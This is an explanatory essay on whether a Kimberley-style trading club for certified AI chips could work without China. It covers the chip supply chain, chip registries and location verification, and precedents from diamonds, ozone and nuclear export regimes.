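# Could a Trading Club for Certified AI Chips Exclude China?

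## What a trading club for certified AI chips would be

A trading club for certified AI chips (a chip club) is a proposed arrangement in which member states would trade advanced AI chips only with states certified as complying with shared AI safety rules. No such club exists. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. A country's compute, the amount of calculation it can put into AI, depends largely on how many of these chips it has and how good they are. A state without a certificate would have to make its own chips, obtain them illicitly or do without.

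The model for the club is the Kimberley Process, a scheme governments have run since 2003 against "conflict diamonds", the rough stones that rebel movements sell to pay for wars. The scheme's text, which the European Union wrote into its own law in December 2002, requires every shipment of rough diamonds to carry a forgery-resistant government certificate and bars participants from trading rough diamonds with non-participants. Any state willing and able to meet the requirements may join. According to the Kimberley Process' *Information for Business*, the participants now represent 86 countries and over 99% of the world trade in rough diamonds, so a state outside the scheme has almost nobody to trade with.

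Chips are a harder case because the most likely outsider is China, a major power with its own chip designers and factories. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. A club without China would withhold something China wants, but it would also leave the country best placed to build a rival supply outside the rules. Some writers would start without China anyway and expect it to join later to get the chips. Others regard such a club as an export-control bloc presented as a safety measure. Still others want China included from the start, as a treaty partner or at least as a customer.

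Much of that disagreement depends on what a few terms mean. Outcasting means enforcing a rule by denying violators the benefits of cooperation, without using force. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* relies on outcasting: a jurisdiction that fails to win certification, because its rules are too lax or it does not enforce them, loses valuable trade relationships. Conditional access promises chips to any state that meets the stated conditions, including states previously denied them. An ordinary export control, which is a state's legal limit on selling listed goods to particular countries, buyers or uses, need not include that promise. If a group of states would keep denying chips to a rival whatever rules the rival followed, the group is an export-control bloc, even if its members certify one another.

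rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* contains a small version of conditional access. Under that plan the US export-licensing agency would let buyers in less trusted countries import additional chips, up to a ceiling of roughly 1,700, if the chips carried a new "High Security" certification. There the certificate belongs to the chip. A chip club would need to certify the buyer's government as well.

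### Who makes AI chips

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, dominate chip design, the first step in production. Nvidia's products account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has a small but growing share.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which can draw finer circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

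Most designers own no factory for this work, so they hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use these wafers.

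An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. Nearly all of it comes from three firms. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung, also of South Korea, took 33%, and Micron of the United States took 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

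Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process it calls CoWoS, and the four American designers take 80–85% of its output. This packaging capacity and HBM go almost exclusively into AI products, so they look like better points of control than the foundry. Inspectors could count AI chips by counting HBM stacks and packaged units, but in the wafer plant they would have to pick the AI chips out from a great many phone processors.

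The finished chips go into data centres. The United States hosts 5,427 of these, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

On this map the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could found a chip club by themselves, and any one of them could cripple it by staying out. But Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution against equating a country's place in the chain with its government's control over it. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are on Vietnam's territory. A founding member would therefore need legal authority over the firm, the plant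 or both, and for some steps two governments would each hold part of that authority.

### What certification would involve

The basic tool is a registry. Each chip would get a unique identity at the factory, and the registry would record its owner and location until the chip is scrapped. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a chain of custody in which officials would track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Officials would also refuse transfers outside the regime by default and halt production at any plant they cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found a location registry in seven and production tracking in six. The three broad verification studies of 2025 among the eight, by Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, include both.

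Such a registry would give governments information they have lacked. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that neither chip exporters nor officials at the US Department of Commerce had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which allowed Epoch AI to estimate national shares of AI compute from trade records, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Such records can show roughly how much compute a country has imported, but not which company is running a given chip.

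Location checks would fill part of the gap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes checks that measure delay as the most promising kind. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server (300,000 kilometres per second, times 0.01 seconds, halved for the two directions). Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer without moving the chip or stealing its key. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

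In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computer engineer Samar Ansari assessed how ready these tools are, rating 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. The ratings most relevant to a chip club are as follows.

| Part of the scheme | Available now or in the near term | Still research |
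|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Analysis of customs data now; registry systems near-term | Physical identities in the silicon that resist cloning |
| Location checks | Timing checks in software near-term, at under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers | Versions in hardware with strong resistance to tampering |
| Audits | Inspection of data centres and factories now | Continuous monitoring able to catch active deception |
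| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | None in principle; the difficulty is coordination among providers |
| Metering of calculations on the chip | Nvidia's H100 already has counters, though built for debugging | Tamper-resistant meters: 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Remote licences and off-switches | Commercial systems that let a chip prove what firmware it runs | Designs that hold against a state with physical access to the chip |

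The left-hand tools mostly establish where a chip is and who owns it. Most AI safety rules would be about what the chip has computed, and checking that depends largely on the right-hand tools. A club founded soon could therefore certify who holds chips fairly well, but it would do rather poorly at certifying how AI developers use them. Waiting for better tools is also risky, because they can be imposed only while chip manufacturing is concentrated enough, and Ansari estimates that this is likely to last about as long as the tools would take to arrive.

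A factory registry would not catch chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company, and they expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The two researchers do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if an owner works to conceal them. New members would have to declare the chips they hold, and the club would have to take some of those declarations on trust.

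The last element is a certificate for the state. Institute for Law & AI's *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave the oversight of firms and AI projects to national regulators. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also restrict exports of specialised hardware to them. This needs no new technology, but national regulators would need information to work from. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without any independent technical means of checking them, so a certified jurisdiction's regulator today would mostly be passing on what companies told it.

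### Chips and diamonds as goods

A chip is easier to certify than a diamond in several respects. The Kimberley text has to provide for licensing artisanal and informal miners, who may work in areas that rebels control. Nobody makes advanced chips informally. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make circuits finer than 14 nanometres, and the leading AI chips come almost entirely from one company.

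Chips are also easier to trace than diamonds. A Kimberley certificate covers a shipment and records its carat weight, value and number of parcels. A parcel may mix stones from several countries, and if someone slips in a conflict diamond, the certificate covers that too. A chip can have its own identity and respond to a verification challenge years after its sale.

Unlike diamonds, chips also become outdated. By January 2026, Nvidia's new B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the older H100 less than a tenth, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 10% of world capacity that added nothing for a year would fall to about 3%. Membership in a chip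 club would therefore bring new benefits every year, and a smuggled stockpile would become less important fairly quickly.

That holds for a country's standing relative to its rivals, but not for a fixed danger. CNAS observed that better algorithms and chips keep reducing how much hardware a developer needs for any particular dangerous capability. Chips too old to matter in a race may still be good enough to build something the rules forbid, so a club that wanted to prevent this would have to keep widening the list of chips it controls.

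Resale is a problem for both goods. An AI chip is small and costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand exceeds supply (Epoch AI, *Topic Overview*, 2026), so smugglers have much the same incentives as they do with stones. Epoch AI's study of smuggling uses evidence from a resale market inside China, which has its own vendors and brokers.

Chips would be harder to control than diamonds mainly because a customer in one country can use a chip in another. A club that copied the Kimberley rule word for word would control the movement of chips but still let anyone with a cloud account use them. As of April 2026, Chinese customers could generally rent computing time abroad without breaking US rules. A location check on a chip rented this way would correctly show it in a member state. To close this route, the club would have to regulate cloud services as well as shipments, though a customer turned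 away by one provider can split the work among several others. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only one restricts cloud access for states outside the agreement.

### The models that proposals have used

Nobody appears to have worked out a chip scheme on the Kimberley model in detail. The more detailed proposals draw on aviation and nuclear control. The proposal for an International AI Organization borrows features from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states oversee their airlines. Haydn Belfield's plan, which Ansari summarises, includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

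It makes sense to look beyond the Kimberley diamond scheme for a model, because Kimberley leaves verification to each participant's own officials, and its review missions need the consent of the state under review. A government deciding whether a rival may have advanced chips would want more independent inspectors. The scheme does, however, offer a flat ban on trade with outsiders and more than twenty years of experience in applying it.

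## Whom the Kimberley Process and other trade clubs managed to exclude

Since 2003 the Kimberley Process has cut several states off from the legal diamond trade, but it has failed to act against one very large state. The Process has 60 participants, including China, Russia, India and the United States, according to its *List of Participants* (2026). They represent 86 countries, because the European Union counts as one participant. When there were only 56 participants, they produced about 99.8% of the world's rough diamonds, according to *KP Basics*, an older page by the Process.

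In a note under its list of participants, the Kimberley Process states that the "rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" has also met the minimum requirements. This wording presumably lets China participate without treating Taiwan as a fellow state. A chip club would need Taiwan from the start, because TSMC is there, and would need similar wording if it hoped to admit China later.

### How the scheme shuts a state out

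Section III of the scheme's founding text, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), bans participants from trading with outsiders, allowing "no shipment of rough diamonds" in from a non-participant or out to one. The ban applies only to participants, so two non-participants may legally trade with each other. The scheme is not a treaty, and each participant applies the ban through its own national law, as the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face* explains.

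The Kimberley Process's founding text has no clause on suspending or expelling participants. A participant that doubts another's compliance informs the chair, who tells the rest and opens a dialogue. Participants make all decisions by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the chair consults them. In 2008 they adopted guidelines for serious non-compliance, with measures ranging from closer analysis of a country's statistics, through extra monitoring and technical help, to suspension of its imports and exports, according to the Kimberley Process (2008) communiqué. Suspension still needs consensus, and nothing in the founding text stops the accused state from objecting.

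### The states that lost their place

The Republic of Congo, the smaller of the two Congos, lost its place in the Kimberley Process in July 2004. Balint-Kurti reported in *Congo Suspended From World* (2004) that a review mission had found the country exporting diamonds at about 100 times its estimated production. Nearly all of the 5.2 million carats it put on the market each year had been smuggled in from neighbouring countries. The mission left on 4 June, and on 9 July the chair removed the country from the list by notice. The European Commission then removed it from the EU's list too. By early August, Congo's mines minister had told parliament that all diamond exports had stopped (Golan, 2004).

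Some exports from the Republic of Congo apparently resumed within a year of its exclusion. Global Witness (2005), a campaign group, found $156 million of industrial diamonds from the country in Lebanon's customs data for February and March 2005. A Lebanese official confirmed the origin of the stones but said they were artificially overvalued, so the true figure may be much smaller. The trade was legal because Lebanon was also outside the scheme, as it had not passed the necessary law.

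Participants readmitted the Republic of Congo at their November 2007 plenary (Kimberley Process, 2007) and approved the resumption of its diamond trade a year later. By then it had been out of the legal market for more than four years. Participants also readmitted Lebanon, which by 2013 was endorsing the suspension of another state.

Venezuela left the Kimberley Process before the other members could expel it. Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group, estimated that the country mined 150,000 carats of diamonds a year, yet it had officially exported only 33,000 carats in its four years as a member, according to the trade news site IDEX Online. In June 2008 several participants, led by the European Commission, persuaded Venezuela to suspend itself (Golan, 2008). Venezuela kept its right to attend meetings and announced a two-year separation, which lasted eight years. Traders told Reuters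 that some smuggling had continued in the meantime (*Venezuela to rejoin global group fighting conflict diamonds*, 2016). Members unanimously readmitted the country in November 2016, according to Arab News (*Venezuela rejoins global group against ‘blood diamonds’*, 2016).

The Central African Republic is the case closest to the scheme's original purpose. In 2013 a coalition of rebel groups overthrew the government, and diamonds were helping to pay for the fighting. The chair's notice, *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic* (Nhlapo, 2013), lists 19 participants that supported a suspension, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Nobody objected, according to the jewellery trade magazine JCK. A year later, participants noted evidence that Central African diamonds were still turning up in international shipments (Kimberley Process, *Administrative Decision on ensuring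 that diamonds from the Central African Republic*, 2014).

Part of the suspension lasted eleven years. From 2016, participants let the country export from zones with government control, no rebel interference, safe movement, and effective monitoring and tracing. Eight districts had qualified by 2019, and participants lifted the remaining embargo in November 2024. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* concludes that the embargo did not stop the smuggling or the financing of conflict. Miners received lower prices, and many moved to gold, which the embargo did not cover. IPIS, a research institute, is not a neutral judge because it belongs to the civil society coalition that criticised how participants handled the case, but the participants' own 2014 decision supports its finding on smuggling.

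The other members lost very little from these exclusions. Venezuela's central bank put the country's former exports at around 3,000 carats a month. At that rate, Venezuela's share of the more than 470 million carats that participants exported in 2007 would have been below 0.01%. The Republic of Congo's declared exports were larger, roughly 1% of the world's carats, but the stones came from its neighbours, so the trade could continue without Congo.

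Some evidence also suggests that members kept the rule. Investigators looked into reports that participants had traded with Turkey between 2004 and 2006, before it joined, and found no sign of such trade. Small states outside the scheme generally wanted to join. Liberia, then under a United Nations diamond embargo, brought its controls up to standard with outside help. The Security Council lifted the embargo in April 2007, Liberia joined in May, and its first official exports left in September.

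### Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Kimberley Process participants had to decide how to treat a member whose diamonds would be hard to replace. Alrosa, Russia's partly state-owned mining company, had produced about 30% of the world's rough diamonds in 2021. The United States and Britain had already sanctioned it. Together with Ukraine, the EU, Australia and Canada, they asked to use a June 2022 meeting in Botswana to discuss the invasion and whether "conflict diamonds" should include diamonds that fund wars waged by states, according to Business Day's *Russia blocks effort to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’ at Botswana meeting* (2022).

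Russia objected. Belarus, Mali, Kyrgyzstan and the Central African Republic backed it, and the final agenda left the war out, SABC News reported. The Central African Republic could still help keep the item off the agenda even though it was under a partial suspension that barred it from exporting most of its diamonds.

The dispute came back at the plenary in November 2022. Ministers from five countries had written to the chair, and some of the letters questioned whether Russia's conduct was consistent with active membership. Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Rejects Efforts to Put Russia on Agenda* reports that participants did not discuss the letters and that the communiqué noted "divergent opinions" on whether they were relevant to the scheme's mandate. According to JCK, the meeting ended without the usual communiqué because participants could not agree on how to refer to the letters. The communiqué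 came out about a week late.

Four years later, participants still have not agreed on how to define conflict diamonds. In May 2025 a group of 15 African producing countries proposed a wider definition, but that November's plenary ended without consensus, and campaigners said the vetoes had come from all sides. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the New Delhi plenary closed on 4 December 2026 with the definition still open, and that the civil society coalition complained that participants "remain unable to agree on whether to even acknowledge concerns" about Russia's war. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reports that the same plenary did agree on four other matters: two concerning the secretariat's finances, one on what to do when there is no vice-chair, and the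 choice of Armenia as the next vice-chair.

Russia had not broken the rule that the Republic of Congo broke, because the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers only those that finance rebel movements and their allies. The difference in treatment therefore doesn't show that the scheme punishes small violators and spares large ones. Ukraine's supporters were trying to change the rule, which is harder than applying it. Still, the consensus requirement would also have let Russia block its own suspension if it had broken an existing rule. A chip club that admitted China on Kimberley's terms would give it the same power, and the obvious remedy is to deny a vote to any state whose compliance is in question.

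Russia's size would have been a problem even without its veto. States outside the Kimberley Process have had about 0.2% of world production to trade among themselves. Russia mined 32% of the world's diamonds by carat weight in 2024, according to Diamond World's *Russia Retains Top Spot as World's Largest Diamond Producer in 2024*. Excluding Russia would have created a sizeable second diamond market. Other excluded states could have turned to it, and a country that cuts and polishes stones would have had a reason to consider leaving the scheme.

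The G7 countries' ban on Russian diamonds, imposed outside the scheme, suggests how a partial exclusion would have gone. Russia kept its Kimberley certificates and could sell elsewhere. Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* reports that Russia was again the largest producer by value in 2025, and that the number of carats it exported fell by 1.8%, against a 7% fall in exports worldwide. Those figures do not show what price Russia got, so the ban may well have cost it money, but Russia clearly still had customers.

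The states that the Kimberley Process excluded were small and had almost nowhere else to sell diamonds legally. Some complied and rejoined. Others kept selling illegally, and the government of the Central African Republic could not have met the conditions in areas it did not control.

### When an outsider would rather join

A simple comparison captures the choice an excluded state faces. Let V be the yearly value to the state of the trade the club controls. Let s be the share of that value the state can still get without the club, by smuggling, trading with other outsiders or making the goods itself. Let c be the yearly cost of complying, including any security the state thinks it loses by letting inspectors in.

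A state that complies gets V − c. A state that stays out gets sV. It is better off complying if V − c > sV, which rearranges to

(1 − s)V > c.

The left side is the part of the trade's value that only the club can provide. V alone is a poor guide to whether a state will join, because a state may value the trade highly and still stay out if it can get most of that value elsewhere.

In an example with invented numbers, a small diamond exporter's trade is worth $50 million a year. Licensing miners, paying customs officers and keeping records would cost $5 million, and the government puts the security cost of foreign inspections at $1 million, so the total cost of membership, c, is $6 million. Outside the club, the exporter could smuggle out 40% of its stones and sell them at half price, so the share of its trade value it would keep, s, is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Membership protects the other 0.8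 × $50 million, or $40 million, at a cost of $6 million, so the exporter joins.

Now suppose a large buyer sets up outside the club, so the exporter can sell more stones at better prices. The table shows how the net gain from joining changes as s rises. The last column is for an exporter whose mines lie next to military bases, so inspections bring its total cost to $35 million.

| Share obtainable without the club (s) | Value that depends on the club | Net gain if c is $6 million | Net gain if c is $35 million |
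|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $40 million | $34 million | $5 million |
| 0.50 | $25 million | $19 million | −$10 million |
| 0.88 | $6 million | 0 | −$29 million |
| 0.90 | $5 million | −$1 million | −$30 million |

The exporter breaks even when s, the share of trade the outsider can replace, equals 1 − c/V. The club keeps its leverage below that threshold, which is 88% when inspections are cheap and 30% when they are expensive. If the cost of inspections (c) exceeds the value of the trade (V), the state would refuse them even under a complete embargo (s = 0).

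Venezuela roughly fits the condition. If the estimate of its production is right, about 19 of every 20 carats it mined while it was a member never appeared in its official exports. Smuggled stones sell for less and bring in no tax, so s was lower than that proportion suggests. Still, little of its trade depended on a certificate. In the Central African Republic the obstacle was c, because a government that does not control its mines cannot comply even if it spends all it can afford.

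The condition leaves out two things that matter for chips. One is whether the outsider trusts the club to open the trade once the outsider complies. If it puts the probability of that at p, the condition becomes p(1 − s)V > c. At an s of 0.2, the exporter with cheap inspections would join if it thought the chance was 15%, whereas the one with military bases would need a chance of at least 87.5%. For an export-control bloc, p is zero by definition, so the outsider has no reason to comply.

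The other is that an outsider can raise s over time by spending money, and being shut out gives it good reason to. The Republic of Congo could not create diamond deposits by investing, but a state with engineers and a large home market can build factories. A club that relies on a low s therefore needs the outsider to give in before its investment pays off.

### China, India and the ozone treaty

China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. The two countries used only a few per cent of the world's CFCs, but both expected to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households, and that growth could have undone much of other countries' cuts.

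Article 4 of the treaty required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Parties later extended the import ban to products such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty could take effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the market left to outsiders was small from the start, which kept s in the condition low. The treaty also allows a form of conditional access, since parties may trade with a state that has not joined if they find that it meets the control measures and it reports its data.

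Other provisions lowered c. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990 the parties also set up a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and the parties promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

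If F is the money on offer, the condition becomes (1 − s)V + F > c. The trade limits and the fund arrived close together, so we cannot tell from China's and India's accessions how much each contributed. But the trade limits were already in the 1987 text, and the two countries did not join until money was offered as well. They had their own CFC plants and enormous home markets, so they could probably have withstood the trade limits for some time.

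It also helped that a fund could cover the costs of compliance, such as new equipment for refrigerator factories. Governments reported their own production and trade figures, and nobody asked to inspect anything secret.

### India and the nuclear suppliers

India's nuclear programme is less encouraging for a chip club. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports. From 1992 its members generally required a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. For India this would have meant giving up its weapons option while China, a neighbour it had fought in 1962, kept nuclear weapons. Successive Indian governments evidently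 valued that option more than access to foreign reactors and uranium.

India therefore continued on its own. Its engineers developed their own series of reactors from the Canadian design, and its industry learned to make the fuel and heavy water they needed. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for the power station it had built at Tarapur, France took over, and Russia supplied some later, although both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again.

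The exclusion hurt India. Its reactors were mostly small, and by 2008 they were running well below capacity because its mines could not supply enough uranium. Nuclear power provided only about 3% of its electricity. The shortage gave India a reason to negotiate, but on terms that left its weapons alone. In September 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the group, which then had 45 members and also decides by consensus, waived its full-inspection requirement for India. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors, built or under construction, to inspectors and kept the rest closed.

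The waiver lowered c until India could accept it. Supporters of the deal could point out that more reactors were now under inspection. Critics could answer that India had waited 34 years and then got the trade without giving up the nuclear weapons the group had formed to prevent. The exclusion had slowed India's civilian nuclear programme much more than its military one.

How strongly China would object to joining a chip club would depend heavily on what the inspectors checked. China might tolerate a count of the chips in its commercial data centres, particularly if the other members accepted the same inspections. Checking what military or intelligence computers were running would be much more like the demand that India refused, and a fund like Montreal's would not make up for it. In that case, the value of s for China, which depends on its own chip production, smuggling and foreign rental,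 would matter less than the club's founders might hope.

### The wider evidence on treaties

Two cases are limited evidence, but *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviews treaties much more broadly. It pools results from the 82 higher-quality studies among 224 that tried to measure what treaties achieved. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime matters and security mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in those weaker fields more effective.

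The finding on enforcement offers some support for a chip club, which has a penalty built in. The finding on trade treaties offers less, because those treaties mostly aim to increase trade, which both sides want, whereas a chip club would restrict trade for safety and belongs with the security treaties. Hoffman and colleagues also grouped enforcement mechanisms together, so their result does not isolate the effect of trade penalties. And governments accept enforcement more readily for rules they already mean to keep, so some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may come from which treaties include it.

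## The case for starting the club without China

Most people who would start a chip club without China hope China will join later. They argue that a few allied states could agree on rules much sooner than all the major powers could, and that these states already control the chips every serious AI developer needs. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) compares AI chips to highly enriched uranium and writes that the allies' power to cut off states that ignore the rules "undergirds the whole agreement".

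The history of other clubs gives some support to starting without China. The Montreal Protocol began without China, which joined within four years, once joining would let it avoid trade limits and receive money. Russia was in the Kimberley Process from the beginning, so it could keep its own conduct off the agenda. A founding group without China could settle the safety and voting rules before China had a veto over them.

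The most detailed versions of the idea are three proposals from 2023 and 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a blunter version of the argument in October 2024.

### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposed an International AI Organization in 2023 that would certify governments. Robert Trager, who works on international relations at Oxford, wrote the report with eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft. To be certified, a government would have to write the agreed standards into its law and show that its regulators could enforce them.

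Trager and colleagues sketch what the standards might contain. A developer would need a licence to train or release any model whose training took more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a threshold that regulators would adjust as algorithms improved. Data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips would need a licence too. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers.

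The standards would cover only civilian AI, not anything a state builds for its armed forces or spies. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see few trade secrets. Both features make joining more acceptable to China, but they also make the certificate less useful to everyone else. An army can use the same chips as a civilian company, so a government that worries mainly about China's military would learn little from a civilian certificate.

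The ban on importing goods made with AI may be a stronger penalty for China than the denial of chips, because China can build its own chip factories but cannot replace lost foreign customers. But AI may soon have some part in designing or making almost any manufactured product, so members would have to either ban a huge range of Chinese goods or draw a fairly arbitrary line between what is banned and what is allowed. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is much harder to control than physical products.

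They also think such bans could survive a challenge under world trade law, which allows measures to protect life, health and essential security. Under the general safety exceptions, a ban must not discriminate arbitrarily, and judges ask whether a government could have reached the same goal with less damage to trade. A club that admitted any state meeting its standards would more easily meet these tests than one that admitted only friendly states.

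Trager and colleagues want an organization that is eventually global, not one designed to exclude China, and they expect China to develop a capable AI regulator of its own. But they recommend that smaller groups start in parallel, because this may be the only way to get an early agreement and because a smaller group's existence could push the others to settle. They list a permanent club of aligned countries as a separate option. It would be quicker to set up and its members would trust each other more, but its drawback would be "undermining legitimacy and standards compliance among other states".

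One of their models, the Financial Action Task Force, did grow this way. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it assesses governments and publishes lists of those with weak controls. China joined in 2007, 18 years later. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to measure whether this has reduced money laundering. The precedent is encouraging for starting small, but the wait for China was long, and supervising AI would require much more of China than supervising banks did.

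According to a footnote in the proposal, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because governments already restrict these exports for other reasons. China could therefore pass every test and still not get the chips. In the earlier condition, this corresponds to a low p, the outsider's estimate of the chance that compliance will give it access to the trade.

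### Making enforcement the default

Sanctions usually suffer from a free-rider problem, because each member would like to keep selling to a violator while the others punish it. Trager and colleagues would deal with this by making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that sold chips to an uncertified state would lose its own certificate, and therefore its trade with all the other members. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues report that some maritime rules already work this way and have worked well.

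The same device makes the club fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the club has four members. Trade with the largest is worth $50 billion a year to any partner, trade with the next largest $20 billion, and trade with each of the two smallest $15 billion. Trade with the one outsider is also worth $15 billion. Each member must choose between trading with states inside the club and trading with states outside it. The table shows what each remaining member could earn, in billions of dollars, by staying and by leaving.

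| Who has already left | Largest member | $20 billion member | Each remaining $15 billion member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 staying, 15 leaving | 80 staying, 15 leaving | 85 staying, 15 leaving |
| One $15 billion member | 35 staying, 30 leaving | 65 staying, 30 leaving | 70 staying, 30 leaving |
| The $20 billion member | 30 staying, 35 leaving | – | 65 staying, 35 leaving |
| The largest member | – | 30 staying, 65 leaving | 35 staying, 65 leaving |

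No member would leave the full club just to trade with the outsider. The club would also survive the loss of one small member, though the largest member would then be close to leaving. If the $20 billion member left, the largest would do better outside and would follow, and then the small members would leave too. Trager and colleagues warn of this kind of cascade. They think the exit of a few key markets, perhaps only one, could reduce the agreement to a weaker version in which states are only asked to enforce it, if it survived at all.

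The example leaves out safety, which might persuade members to stay even at an economic loss. It also treats members only as markets. Because Taiwan supplies chips, it would matter far more to a chip club than its purchases suggest, and its departure could do as much damage as the departure of the United States.

### Paying states to join

Chips for Peace, proposed by O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, would offer states more than chips. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting either effort.

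The regulation would deal only with catastrophes, such as an AI model that helps someone engineer a pathogen or an AI agent that escapes human control. Developers would test new models for dangerous capabilities, and each state could decide how to treat models that had none. Officials would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that supply the most computing power.

The benefits O'Keefe proposes are meant mainly for poorer states, which could choose among subsidised use of AI models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training for their own institutions, and cash. The Montreal Protocol had a similar fund, which helped bring in China, but China is unlikely to need subsidised American models. The benefits would do more to keep other countries from siding with China, and O'Keefe expects China to compete for those countries by offering technology with fewer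 conditions.

Sharing benefits generously is risky because a state might take them and then leave. O'Keefe wants members to share benefits they can withstand losing this way. That seems to favour things the club can withdraw, such as access to a model running in a member's data centre, over chips or copies of the model, which the recipient could keep.

To stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement, members would coordinate export controls on chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of risky models (the numbers that make up a trained model). A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced AI hardware and software. O'Keefe acknowledges that the arrangement could at first "look much like a new multilateral export control regime", a modern version of CoCom, the committee through which Western states limited sales to the Soviet bloc. Unlike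 CoCom, it would let in most states willing to accept the package, though O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be for democracies only.

O'Keefe concedes several other weaknesses. Nobody knows whether members can verify compliance at a price they will accept. The plan works best while private companies build the most advanced AI, because governments will find it harder to regulate their own projects. Governments may also go easy on national champions. Arms-control bodies have also been chronically underfunded.

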